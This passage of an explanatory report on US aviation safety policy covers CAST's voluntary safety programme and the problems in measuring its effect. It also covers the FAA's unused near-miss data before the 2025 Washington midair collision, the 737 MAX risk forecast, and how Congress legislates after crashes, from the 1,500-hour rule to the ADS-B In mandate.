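| Risk that CAST's projects should have removed | 73% | By September 2007 | AeroSafety World |
| Fatality risk | 83% | 1998 to 2008 | FAA |
| Deaths per 100 million passengers | 95% | 20 years to 2018 | FAA |

The original goal was to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent by 2007. The first figure in the table is the closest to that measure, and it falls short of the goal. The 83 per cent figure exceeds 80 per cent, but it uses a different measure and ends a year later. Accounts of the Collier Trophy, a major aviation award that CAST won for its work up to 2008, cited the 83 per cent figure. According to NASA, the US space agency and a member of CAST, the nomination came from the airlines' trade association, which was also a member.

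Fatality risk depends on the share of people on board who die. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) expresses it in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one, so a cargo crash that kills both pilots counts as much as one that kills everyone on a full airliner. This measure gives cargo crews far more weight than the FAA's benefit-cost analysis did when the agency left them out of the fatigue rule.

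By this measure, the 65 accidents on US airlines between 2000 and 2022 add up to 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. One total loss can more than double a typical year's figure, so any percentage fall depends heavily on the years compared. The FAA's 2018 account doesn't give the starting and final rates behind the 83 per cent figure or the number of years it averaged.

CAST's next goal was to halve fatality risk again between 2010 and 2025. AVweb's *FAA Aims To Cut Commercial Accidents By Half* reported that the team also planned to collect data from more regional airlines and from maintenance and air traffic control. CAST does not appear to have published a final result.

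The nearest official measure is the number of deaths per 100 million people on board US airlines. The Department of Transportation (2019) reported rates between 0.1 and 0.6 for the fiscal years 2016 to 2019, against targets of 5.7 to 6.4. Ten times as many people could have died in any of those years without the FAA missing its target. For the year to September 2025, the target on the federal performance website was below 4.4. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US revamps FAA aiming to improve safety oversight* that the Washington collision in January 2025 killed 67 people. US airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so that accident alone would put the rate at about 6.7, which misses the target.

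### How much of the fall did CAST cause?

The FAA attributes the 83 per cent reduction to both CAST and "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Their effects are hard to separate because the changes happened over the same period, and no group of similar airlines went without CAST's measures to provide a comparison. Terrain warnings, for example, count as a success for CAST, for the FAA's rule and for the engineers who designed the equipment. The first measure against engine failures also depended on FAA airworthiness directives, which made the extra inspections mandatory.

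Part of the fall may have been a return to normal after a bad period. The 841 deaths before CAST's formation averaged about 336 a year, compared with about 176 a year for 1988 to 1997 as a whole. Deaths would probably have dropped from that peak even if nobody had acted. The effect on the 83 per cent figure depends on the starting figure, which the FAA does not give.

Crash counts are also too small to show quickly whether safety has improved as planned. If the true average in 2007 had been four fatal accidents a year instead of the planned two, there would still have been about a 24 per cent chance of two or fewer that year, which would have appeared to meet the goal.

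The 73 per cent estimate avoids this problem because it does not depend on the number of new crashes. But it is a forecast of what the projects should achieve, although AeroSafety World also presents it as the decline that actually happened. The data group calculated it by estimating how much the projects would have reduced the risk of accidents between 1987 and 2000. Many of the projects came from studying accidents in the same period, so they were likely to do well on that test. A fairer test would use accidents the teams had not studied.

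In 2000 GAO found that only one of the five teams with measures under way had a good way to tell whether its measures worked. The wider FAA programme that included CAST also had no adequate system for checking whether participants had kept their commitments. GAO (2000) later recorded its recommendation on tracking as implemented. By then the FAA was tracking compliance with the plan, along with a forecast of how well the measures would work (their "predicted effectiveness").

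A better method would be to compare airlines that adopted measures at different times. If unstable approaches, which often precede landing accidents, fell first at the airlines that changed their training first, that would be good evidence that the training helped. ASIAS may hold the data for such a study, but outsiders would need the airlines' permission to use it.

### What voluntary action gains and loses

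The main advantage of voluntary action is speed. Members can start as soon as they agree, whereas the terrain-warning rule took 19 months from proposal to final text and then allowed five more years for compliance. The White House commission cited Boeing, which in January 1997 had a plan to modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737s. The commission expected Boeing to finish much of the work before the government could complete a rule. The FAA still proposed directives that March to make the changes mandatory.

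Voluntary measures also suit hazards for which the FAA could not defend an estimate of future deaths. CAST could try to reduce false terrain alerts without first calculating how many people they would kill. Changes to training and procedures are also easier to revise than a regulation if they turn out badly.

However, avoiding rules can become a goal in itself. One of CAST's feasibility tests favours measures that don't need a lengthy regulatory process. A separate cabin-safety group in the same FAA programme went further and excluded any measure that would require a new regulation. It dealt with child seats mainly by handing out brochures from an earlier FAA campaign. GAO found that the group had not finished distributing some of its cabin-safety brochures, although the Department of Transportation had reported all the work as complete.

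A second weakness is that CAST did not handle accidents involving small commuter aircraft, which accounted for 24 of the 85 fatal accidents in US commercial aviation between 1988 and 1997. It passed them to the group for private flying because the aircraft and the accidents had more in common with that sector. GAO worried that the resulting training would not reach commuter pilots. The FAA replied that trade associations would pass it on.

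The FAA can put some pressure on airlines that ignore CAST. Since 2018 every scheduled US airline has had to run a safety management system, and inspectors check whether the airline has used it to assess the risks that CAST and ASIAS have identified. If not, the FAA may inspect the airline more often. This is weaker than a rule because the airline must consider the risk but may choose how to respond.

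The public also sees less of the reasoning behind CAST's decisions than behind FAA rules. When the FAA left cargo pilots out of the fatigue rule, their union could read the agency's calculations and challenge them in court. CAST releases public versions of its reports, collected in SKYbrary's *CAST Reports*, but the airline data behind its later decisions stay private. Publishing the data would allow more public scrutiny, but airlines might then stop supplying them.

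CAST has since become part of a larger body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which also covers other kinds of flying. Commercial UAV News reported in 2026 that a similar group for drones had also joined. The team's *USAST FAQ* gives several reasons for the change, and the first is to identify and manage risk faster.

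## Why did safety data not prevent the 2025 Washington collision?

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft in the deadliest US air accident since 2001. The FAA already had years of data on close encounters between helicopters and airliners there, and had been sharing safety data with airlines through ASIAS for well over a decade. The data did not prevent the collision because the FAA never put the evidence together and had no rule for when it had to act. The Army had collected almost no evidence of its own.

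### Two aircraft at 278 feet

The jet was arriving from Wichita with 64 people on board. The controller asked its crew to land on runway 33, a short runway, instead of the busy main one. To reach runway 33, the jet had to turn and descend across the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the river's eastern bank on Route 4, a helicopter route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The helicopter's pilot was taking an annual test with night vision goggles.

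NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, reconstructs the last two minutes. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. He told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor radio reception kept them from hearing the word "circling", a clue that the jet would turn across the river. The instructor on board replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approved. The instructor was probably looking at another of the five airliners approaching in the dark. Seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch at that moment and blocked the instruction.

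The jet's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) sounded a "Traffic, traffic" alert about 20 seconds before impact. It gave no instruction to climb or descend because its designers had disabled those instructions below 900 feet to limit false alarms.

The helicopter was at about 278 feet, but its crew probably believed they were below 200. Small errors that the Army's standards allowed in the altimeter system had added up to about 100 feet, which was more than the vertical gap between a helicopter at 200 feet and a landing jet. In *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025), an urgent report issued six weeks after the accident, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that height over the eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33, and that the gap would be smaller farther from the bank.

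### The near-miss record

After the accident, the NTSB collected counts of earlier encounters near the airport from several databases.

| Evidence | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data in ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | Less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Radar data in ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | Less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
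| FAA flight tracks, Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | No more than 500 feet apart | 348 |
| TCAS records from airliners | 2021 to 2024 | Instructions to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 78 |
| Voluntary reports from airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls with helicopters | 85 |

The largest number is the least informative, because the airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period and two aircraft almost a mile apart may be in no danger if the pilots can see each other. The 85 closest encounters on radar are more worrying, although they made up only 0.009 per cent of operations.

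Even those 85 encounters do not show how likely a collision was, because 39 months without one is consistent with very different levels of risk. If each encounter had a 1 per cent chance of ending in a collision, the airport could expect one about every four years, but there would still be a 43 per cent chance of none in those 39 months. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the airport could expect one about every 38 years.

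The FAA did not need to know which was right. At $14.2 million for each death prevented, avoiding 67 deaths is worth about $950 million. If moving the route had cost a hypothetical $1 million a year, the move would have paid for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a collision by about one in 950. Moving the route also required no new regulation. FAA staff described helicopter routes as "recommended paths", and the agency updated its helicopter route charts every 56 days. Neither the benefit-cost test nor slow rulemaking can explain why Route 4 stayed where it was.

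The helicopter chart was a response to a near miss. In the 1980s a controller at the same airport cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter for take-off at about the same time, and the airliner's captain had to abandon his take-off. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published one in 1986. The FAA did not significantly change the layout of the routes before the 2025 collision.

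### Four points at which a warning can fail

A warning can prevent an accident only if someone collects the evidence, analyses it, and passes it to a person with authority who acts on it. The FAA and the Army failed at different steps.

| Point of failure | FAA | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Not collected | Had most of the evidence, with gaps at low altitude | Collected almost none |
| Not analysed | Did not study helicopter encounters at this airport separately | Rarely looked at outside data |
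| Not passed on | Did not tell helicopter operators about their near misses | Did not take part in ASIAS |
| Not acted on | Did not move the route or mark the danger area | Little sign that a warning got this far |

Defence Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters, but an Army official testified that the programme had no funding. Pilots could report near misses, but hardly any did. The Army's database for October 2019 to February 2025 contained 24 events, none of them near the airport. Yet FAA flight tracks showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 in the 13 months up to the collision went above the altitude limit at some point. Not all of those flights were the Army's, but most helicopter traffic near the airport was military.

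The safety officer of the battalion involved spent about a quarter of his time on aviation safety and the rest on workplace hazards. In November 2024 an Army inspection rated the battalion's safety management 94 per cent compliant, but the NTSB could not find out how the inspectors calculated the score. The battalion earned the high score for having procedures in place, and it was evidently a poor guide to whether pilots used them.

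The FAA had the flight tracks but used them mainly to study efficiency. Its national monitoring combined all the traffic at each airport, so the helicopter problem did not stand out. On one common measure, Reagan National looked safer than average, with 13.9 TCAS instructions per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. But this measure left out the last 900 feet of the descent, where the collision happened.

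Another FAA system automatically flags risky encounters for staff to review. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. But an encounter could be dangerous even if everyone followed the rules, because controllers were allowed to let pilots keep clear of each other by eye.

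PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, studied its own pilots' reports and shared data through ASIAS, but it had no access to the FAA's distance measurements and had not identified a heightened risk of hitting a helicopter. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners. One changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that telling the others might have reduced the risk.

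The FAA also did not act on warnings from its own staff. In May 2023, staff at the regional radar centre proposed reducing arrivals. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026), the proposal never reached the right managers. Associated Press' *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) reports instead that the FAA turned it down.

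Fear may have kept some staff from reporting other hazards. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told investigators that managers discouraged reports because such reports made the facility "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns. However, controllers said they felt comfortable using the confidential reporting system, and they had filed 520 reports about the airport in about 12 years.

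In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to the site of the 2025 accident. Tower controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any record of the proposal or of a reply, so this account depends on participants' memories.

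The evidence for a later request is stronger. In 2022 the group proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the site of the later collision. The manager of the FAA's charting office testified that her office received the request in 2023 but did not add the hotspots, because "hotspot" referred to dangers on the ground and the chart's specification did not include hotspots. The FAA was also supposed to review the chart every year, but could not produce a record of doing so.

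The FAA's own controllers had identified the hazard, the location and a workable remedy, which is strong evidence of neglect, although the security objection may have been serious. The case also fits the claim that deaths trigger changes. The FAA restricted helicopter flights immediately after the collision and removed that part of Route 4 from its charts 44 days later.

### What the NTSB concluded

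In January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. Its statement of probable cause first lists the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to review the route and the data or to act on recommendations. The statement also lists the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. Other causes include the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the controller's workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. Enough staff were on duty to give helicopters their own controller, but the supervisor had left one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes.

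Asking pilots to look harder would not have solved the problem. An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the pilot's field of view, so it attracts little attention. In research cited by the NTSB, the chance of spotting another aircraft in daylight at a closing speed of 120 knots reached 85 per cent only 12 seconds before impact. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

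The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require ADS-B In, cockpit equipment that receives the position broadcasts of nearby aircraft and can alert pilots to them. The FAA rejected any additional requirement in 2023 and again in November 2024, less than three months before the collision. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a system using ADS-B In could have given the jet's crew their first alert 59 seconds before impact. The estimate comes from a simulation in which the alert included the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance.

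The estimate shows when the pilots would have heard an alert, but not whether they would have spotted the helicopter in time. The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position, because its transponder was set up incorrectly. The jet would have needed to get that position another way, such as from a ground station relaying radar data.

The helicopter crew already had a version of this equipment. Their tablets could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but pilots usually strapped the tablets to their thighs and rarely looked at them when flying low. The crew could not have heard an audible alert over the noise of the helicopter.

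Another simulation tested a newer collision-avoidance system, modified to give instructions down to 300 feet. The system reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. The simulation covered only the circumstances of this accident, though the Associated Press described the result as eliminating 90 per cent of all near misses.

### The 737 MAX forecast

In the Washington case, the FAA never used its evidence to make a forecast. It did make one after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, but a second crash still followed.

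On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on how crews should respond. In December FAA staff completed a risk assessment, which the House transportation committee released a year later. The staff estimated that, without a software change, about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

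The forecast of 15 crashes is less damning than it appears because it covered several decades and a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, that would mean one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 were in service in early 2019, so on these assumptions the chance of another crash in the four months between the directive and the Ethiopian accident was about 1 per cent. An official might have thought that risk acceptable while a correction was on the way.

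The weak point was the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly, which the committee's chairman attributed to the FAA's staff. At the time, two crews were known to have faced the fault in service. One had landed safely with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, and the other had crashed. If the assumption were right, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would have been only 2 per cent. Two flights are too few to establish the true rate, but they were a good reason to doubt the assumption. If half of all crews failed, the chance of a second crash in those four months would have been almost 50 per cent.

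The FAA had therefore collected and analysed the evidence, though its analysis relied on a doubtful assumption. But no level of predicted risk would have grounded the aircraft automatically, so officials could receive a forecast of 15 crashes and still decide to wait.

### What the FAA has changed since the collision

FAA officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed signs of the danger in Washington. The agency told the Associated Press that it would "diligently consider" the new recommendations. It has cut arrivals at the airport from 36 an hour to 30. A rule issued in January 2026 restricts the use of runway 33 when helicopters are nearby. The FAA has also reviewed its helicopter charts nationwide and set an October 2026 deadline for updating them. At the hearing, an official supported requiring ADS-B In, reversing the position the FAA had taken eight months earlier.

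The FAA now uses distance measurements to look for places where helicopters and airliners come too close. It has also applied machine learning to incident reports. For the investigation, an AI model sorted reports about the airport by theme and picked out missed traffic warnings and evasive manoeuvres on approaches to runway 33. NTSB staff read 13 reports from a separate public database and found two themes missing from the model's summary: controllers handling helicopters and airliners at once, and helicopters flying too high. Both became part of the official explanation of the accident. Because the staff and the model read different reports, this was not a fair test of the model. Years earlier, the tower's controllers had identified the danger at runway 33 without AI, so faster analysis would not have removed the main obstacle.

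As part of the response, the FAA is replacing its separate safety management systems with a single one and setting up a safety office. The NTSB instead recommended outside scrutiny through an audit by the department's inspector general and an independent panel on safety culture. In February 2026 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that the FAA had started to evaluate its data but still lacked "a simple definition of what a close call is", according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA* (2026).

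The FAA has acted on a warning at least once since the collision. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told lawmakers in December 2025 that staff had identified controller workload as a growing risk and that the agency had temporarily reduced flights in response.

### Deciding in advance when to act

The Washington and 737 MAX cases suggest that predicting an accident does little good unless someone is required to act when the risk reaches a set level. For example, the FAA could close a helicopter route if aircraft came within 500 feet of each other three times in a month, and keep it closed until a named official either approved a remedy or explained in writing why the route should reopen. The limit of three is invented, but Routes 1 and 4 together averaged at least four such encounters a month from 2018. Under a rule like this, a named official would have had to decide to keep the route open.

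The choice of measure matters as much as the limit. A rule based on TCAS instructions would have singled out 113 of 257 airports before Reagan National. A limit that is too low causes frequent nuisance alarms. The tower's alarm for aircraft on converging paths was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and researchers estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of such alarms are a nuisance. The tower's alarm sounded again 26 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, but did not issue the urgent safety alert that FAA procedures called for.

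The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter and publish a database of them, but did not propose how many encounters would require action. It also recommended that the FAA design every helicopter route with vertical separation from the paths of arriving and departing aircraft, which may be more effective. A standard with an adequate minimum distance would have ruled out Route 4 as drawn, even if no near miss had occurred.

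## Why does Congress act after crashes, and does it choose the right remedies?

Congress acts after crashes because a crash makes voters and politicians notice a problem at the same time, and because airlines and their passengers, rather than Congress, pay for the remedy. The resulting law usually contains proposals that someone had already worked out, and not all of them address the cause of the crash. The collision-alert mandate that congressional negotiators agreed on in December 2026 mostly does. The clearest example of one that does not is the rule that new airline pilots need about 1,500 hours of flying experience.

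### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known explanation comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy for a book published in 1984. He built on older research suggesting that problems and solutions often exist independently, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts. In Kingdon's account, specialists develop proposals for years, sometimes before anyone wants them. Meanwhile, new problems come to light, and elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians will support. A law becomes possible during what Kingdon called a policy window, the short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A persistent advocate, such as a senator or a campaigner, usually has to connect the proposal to the problem before the window closes.

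Statistics are often not enough to draw attention to a problem. The FAA's records of close encounters near Washington were a warning, but few people outside the agency knew about them. A disaster is much harder to overlook. Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later defined the term more precisely, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote his definition in *During Disaster*. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and the harm must be concentrated on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time.

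An airliner crash meets every condition, but road deaths are too common and too scattered to do so. In the week that TWA Flight 800 killed 230 people, 842 died on American roads, according to Cobb and Primo's *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (2003). The national media covered none of the road accidents, but the TWA crash became the year's biggest news story. Days after the crash, 83 per cent of regular fliers told pollsters that airlines and the government should spend more on safety, even if fares rose. Cobb and Primo warn that crashes are so rare that they are almost random, so the latest one may be a poor guide to the next danger.

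Birkland's early studies measured how much attention an issue received, usually in the two years after an event, and compared this with the deaths, damage and number of people affected. That method shows whether politicians talked more about an issue, but not whether they understood it better. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland admitted that he had not studied the content of these debates. He also called his earlier theory, that disasters teach policymakers about the real problem, "at best incomplete". Advocates can turn a disaster into a symbol and use it to promote remedies they already favoured.

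Birkland also studied aviation security after 11 September 2001. Most of the measures Congress adopted were older ideas, although some changes to cockpit security were new. Two months after the attacks, Congress ordered the government to screen all checked baggage for explosives by the end of 2002. According to Government Executive's *It Takes a Tragedy* (2003), this came 13 years after a bomb in the luggage hold destroyed Pan Am 103. The 2001 hijackers had not put bombs in checked baggage, but their attack made it politically possible to adopt a sensible remedy for that separate problem.

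### Do more deaths bring a bigger response?

Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues (2006), in *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents*, applied Birkland's idea to airline safety. They started with 137 accidents and serious incidents from 1988 to 2003 and asked 14 experts which had changed policy, regulation or technology. They used the six replies they received and official records to choose 14 "milestone" accidents. They also counted about 139 congressional hearings and 18 laws on aviation safety over the period.

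All 14 milestones involved deaths, but the scale of the response did not closely match the number of deaths. In April 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and one flight attendant died. Congress held seven hearings on ageing aircraft and passed two laws, one on safety research that year and one on ageing aircraft in 1991. Fewer hearings and regulatory actions followed the 1994 crash of USAir 427, which killed 132 people. This may be because anyone could see what had happened to the Aloha aircraft, whereas investigators took more than four years to explain the USAir crash.

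The study cannot show how often a crash leads to a law, because the researchers chose accidents they already knew had consequences. Its appendix does list accidents that did not count as milestones, including the 1988 cargo fire at Nashville, which killed nobody but foreshadowed the ValuJet crash.

### The laws of 1958, 2010 and 2020

| Law | Accidents that preceded it | Time from first accident to law | Main remedy |
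|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Act of 1958 | Grand Canyon collision, 1956, and two more collisions in 1958 | 26 months | One agency to control civil and military air traffic |
| Airline safety act of 2010 | Colgan Air 3407, 2009 | 18 months | Stricter pilot qualifications, training and rest |
| Aircraft certification act of 2020 | Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 26 months | Closer FAA control of how manufacturers certify aircraft |

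The 1958 law fits Kingdon's account closely. President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to study the crowded airways before the Grand Canyon collision killed 128 people in June 1956. Curtis recommended a single independent aviation agency in May 1957, but Congress set up only a temporary board that year. In April and May 1958, military jets collided with airliners over Nevada and Maryland, in accidents that together killed 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency the day after the Maryland collision, and Eisenhower signed it three months later. The problem had been obvious for two years and the proposal was already a year old, but the new collisions probably made it harder for the armed forces to defend a separate system of air traffic control.

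DeLeo and colleagues cite research showing that a single disaster often fails to create an opportunity for policy change, and that repeated experience of the same problem is more likely to do so. Congress's response to the 737 MAX crashes is consistent with this. Three weeks before the first crash, in October 2018, Congress had told the FAA to delegate more of its certification work to manufacturers. It reversed direction after the second crash, passing a law in 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and requires the agency to approve the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. Both measures address a real failure, since Boeing had not fully explained to the FAA how its flight-control software worked.

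Both MAX crashes happened abroad, unlike the accidents that led to the FAA's rules on cabin fires, collisions and cargo holds. But an American company built the aircraft and the FAA approved it, so Congress could treat the crashes as an American failure.

The 2020 law also shows how hard deadlines can be to keep. It barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for sorting and displaying warnings to pilots. When two new versions of the 737 MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety changes.

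### How an order from Congress bypasses the benefit-cost test

The benefit-cost test comes mainly from presidential orders, which cannot override a law. The FAA may still calculate the costs and benefits of a rule that Congress has ordered, but it cannot refuse to issue the rule because the result is unfavourable. The Air Current gives this as one reason crash victims' families increasingly turn to Congress after years of inaction by the FAA. How much of the test still applies depends on the wording of the law.

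| What the law does | What the FAA can still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a rule on a subject | Who must comply and how strict the rule is, partly on grounds of cost | Pilot fatigue, 2010 |
| Orders specific equipment by a date | Technical details | Collision-avoidance equipment, 1987 |
| Sets a requirement that takes effect by itself | Very little | 1,500-hour rule, 2010 |

A rough calculation shows why this matters for ADS-B In, the traffic-alert equipment that the FAA had declined to require. Suppose the FAA had to justify requiring it based only on past major airliner collisions. One collision with 67 deaths in the 38 years after Cerritos, at $14.2 million for each death prevented, comes to about $25 million a year. Preventing all such collisions for 20 years would be worth about $265 million at a 7 per cent discount rate. If 100,000 aircraft needed new equipment, the rule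 would fail a cost-benefit test if it cost more than $2,650 per aircraft.

That figure is too low, because ADS-B In could also prevent collisions between small private aircraft, which are more common. But the same calculation in 2024 would probably have produced a benefit of zero for airliners, because no comparable collision had happened since airlines finished installing their current collision-avoidance equipment in 1993.

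Even when Congress orders a rule, the FAA can take more than a decade to finish it. Congress passed a law on ageing aircraft in 1991, after the Aloha accident, but the FAA did not complete its main rule on the subject until January 2005. In 2010 Congress ordered a database of pilots' training and employment records, and the FAA did not finish the rule for it until 2021.

### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much while approaching Buffalo, New York. The pilots received a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it to gain speed. The aircraft crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

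At the time of the Colgan crash, a first officer, the second pilot in the cockpit, could join an airline with a commercial licence, which took about 250 hours of flying. The 2010 law required first officers to hold the same class of certificate as captains, which generally takes 1,500 hours. But the Colgan captain had about 3,400 hours and the first officer about 2,200, so both already had more than that. The NTSB made 25 new recommendations after the crash, and The Air Current reports that the higher requirement was not among them. The FAA found that the change would cost airlines a great deal without meaningfully improving safety, but it had to go ahead because the law would take effect anyway.

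Congress probably chose the rule because it was simple. The certificate already existed, so nobody had to design anything, and voters can easily understand why 1,500 hours sounds safer than 250. The House passed a version of the requirement in October 2009, almost four months before the NTSB finished its investigation.

The accident record cannot separate the effect of the requirement from the effects of the same law's other changes, which included better training in recovering from a stall and new limits on pilots' working hours. Supporters can point to the almost 16 years after Colgan in which US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash, but more than four of those years passed before the requirement took effect in mid-2013.

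Flight hours may also be a weak measure of skill. Many new pilots build up their hours by teaching beginners in small propeller aircraft, which gives them little practice in flying an airliner with another pilot. But experience may help in emergencies that did not arise on the Colgan flight. The law lets former military pilots qualify with 750 hours and graduates of approved aviation courses with 1,000. Researchers could study the effect of experience by comparing how these pilots perform at the airlines, though they would have to allow for differences in training.

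Airlines say the rule caused a severe shortage of pilots at regional carriers. Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic Airways and now heads the FAA, was one of the executives who made this argument. His company stood to benefit from a larger supply of pilots, and pilots' unions from a smaller one. If the shortage did cause airlines to drop flights to small cities, some passengers would have driven instead. The FAA rejected a child-seat requirement because of this same effect, but here Congress acted without waiting for the agency to weigh it.

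The rest of the 2010 law matched the accident better. The captain had responded wrongly to a stall, and the law ordered stall training. He had also failed several flight tests, not all of which Colgan knew about, and the database was meant to show airlines such failures. Congress responded to real causes but also added a popular requirement that had little to do with them. DeLeo and colleagues warn that passing a law after a disaster is not evidence that legislators have learned from it.

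A mistake in a law is also harder to correct than one in an FAA rule, because the agency cannot change the law. Before passing the 2024 aviation law, members of Congress argued over whether to let pilots count more simulator time towards the 1,500 hours, but they left the requirement as it was.

### ADS-B In after the Washington collision

The proposal to require ADS-B In was much better prepared. Since January 2020 the FAA had required aircraft in most busy airspace to broadcast their positions, but not to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. Senate leaders said the NTSB had recommended the receiving equipment 18 times, according to AIN's *Safety Bill Takes Step Forward in House with ADS-B In Requirements*.

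The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, without opposition in December 2025, less than a year after the collision. The White House and the Defense Department supported it, but the Defense Department withdrew its support on 24 February 2026, the day of the House vote, citing cost and the risk of revealing military flights. The House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds majority that its fast-track procedure required, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the two bills. The same vote would have passed the bill under the ordinary procedure, which requires only a simple majority.

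House committee leaders had just introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they said addressed all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations from the collision, including those on controller training and helicopter routes. The original version told the FAA to decide through rulemaking which collision-avoidance technology was appropriate, rather than requiring ADS-B In. This would have given the FAA more flexibility, but it might also have brought back the benefit-cost test, which had never favoured equipment for rare collisions.

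Two days after the House vote, the NTSB's members wrote that many key provisions fell short of their recommendations and that they could not support the bill as it stood. They also published a comparison of the bill with each recommendation. The House committees then rewrote the bill with NTSB staff. The new version required ADS-B In by the end of 2031, and the NTSB said it would address the board's recommendations. The House passed it 396 to 10 on 14 April. The victims' families welcomed the changes but withheld their endorsement because they wanted firmer deadlines.

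The two chambers then had to agree on one text. They settled the civilian terms in November, as Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported, but continued to negotiate over military aircraft. On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders announced a final agreement. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, and other reports give its main terms:

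- Aircraft that must broadcast their positions must also have ADS-B In by 31 December 2031, with exceptions for some special and experimental aircraft.
- Larger aircraft need equipment built into the cockpit, while some smaller ones may use portable receivers.
- Military aircraft on routine or training flights may no longer use the exception for sensitive missions to avoid broadcasting.
- The FAA must review helicopter routes across the country, and independent experts must review how the agency manages safety.

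The agreement had not become law by 9 December 2026. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), an Associated Press report, said leaders expected to include it in a large year-end bill, perhaps one to fund the government. Two days after the announcement, the families were still pressing for a vote before Congress adjourned, according to Focal News' *Congress Reaches Deal on Aviation Safety Bill* (2026).

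Even if Congress passes the bill, its full benefit will take years. The FAA would have a year to propose the detailed rule, and some operators could ask for up to two years beyond the 2031 deadline to install built-in equipment, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). The main deadline falls almost seven years after the collision. Airlines had a little over seven years after Cerritos to finish installing the earlier equipment, so an order from Congress has not made this stage much faster.

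ADS-B In fits the accident better than the 1,500-hour rule fit the Colgan crash. It could have given the jet's crew almost a minute's warning. The agreement also deals with a weakness in the equipment, which works best when the other aircraft is broadcasting its position. The Army helicopter was not broadcasting, although it was only on a training flight.

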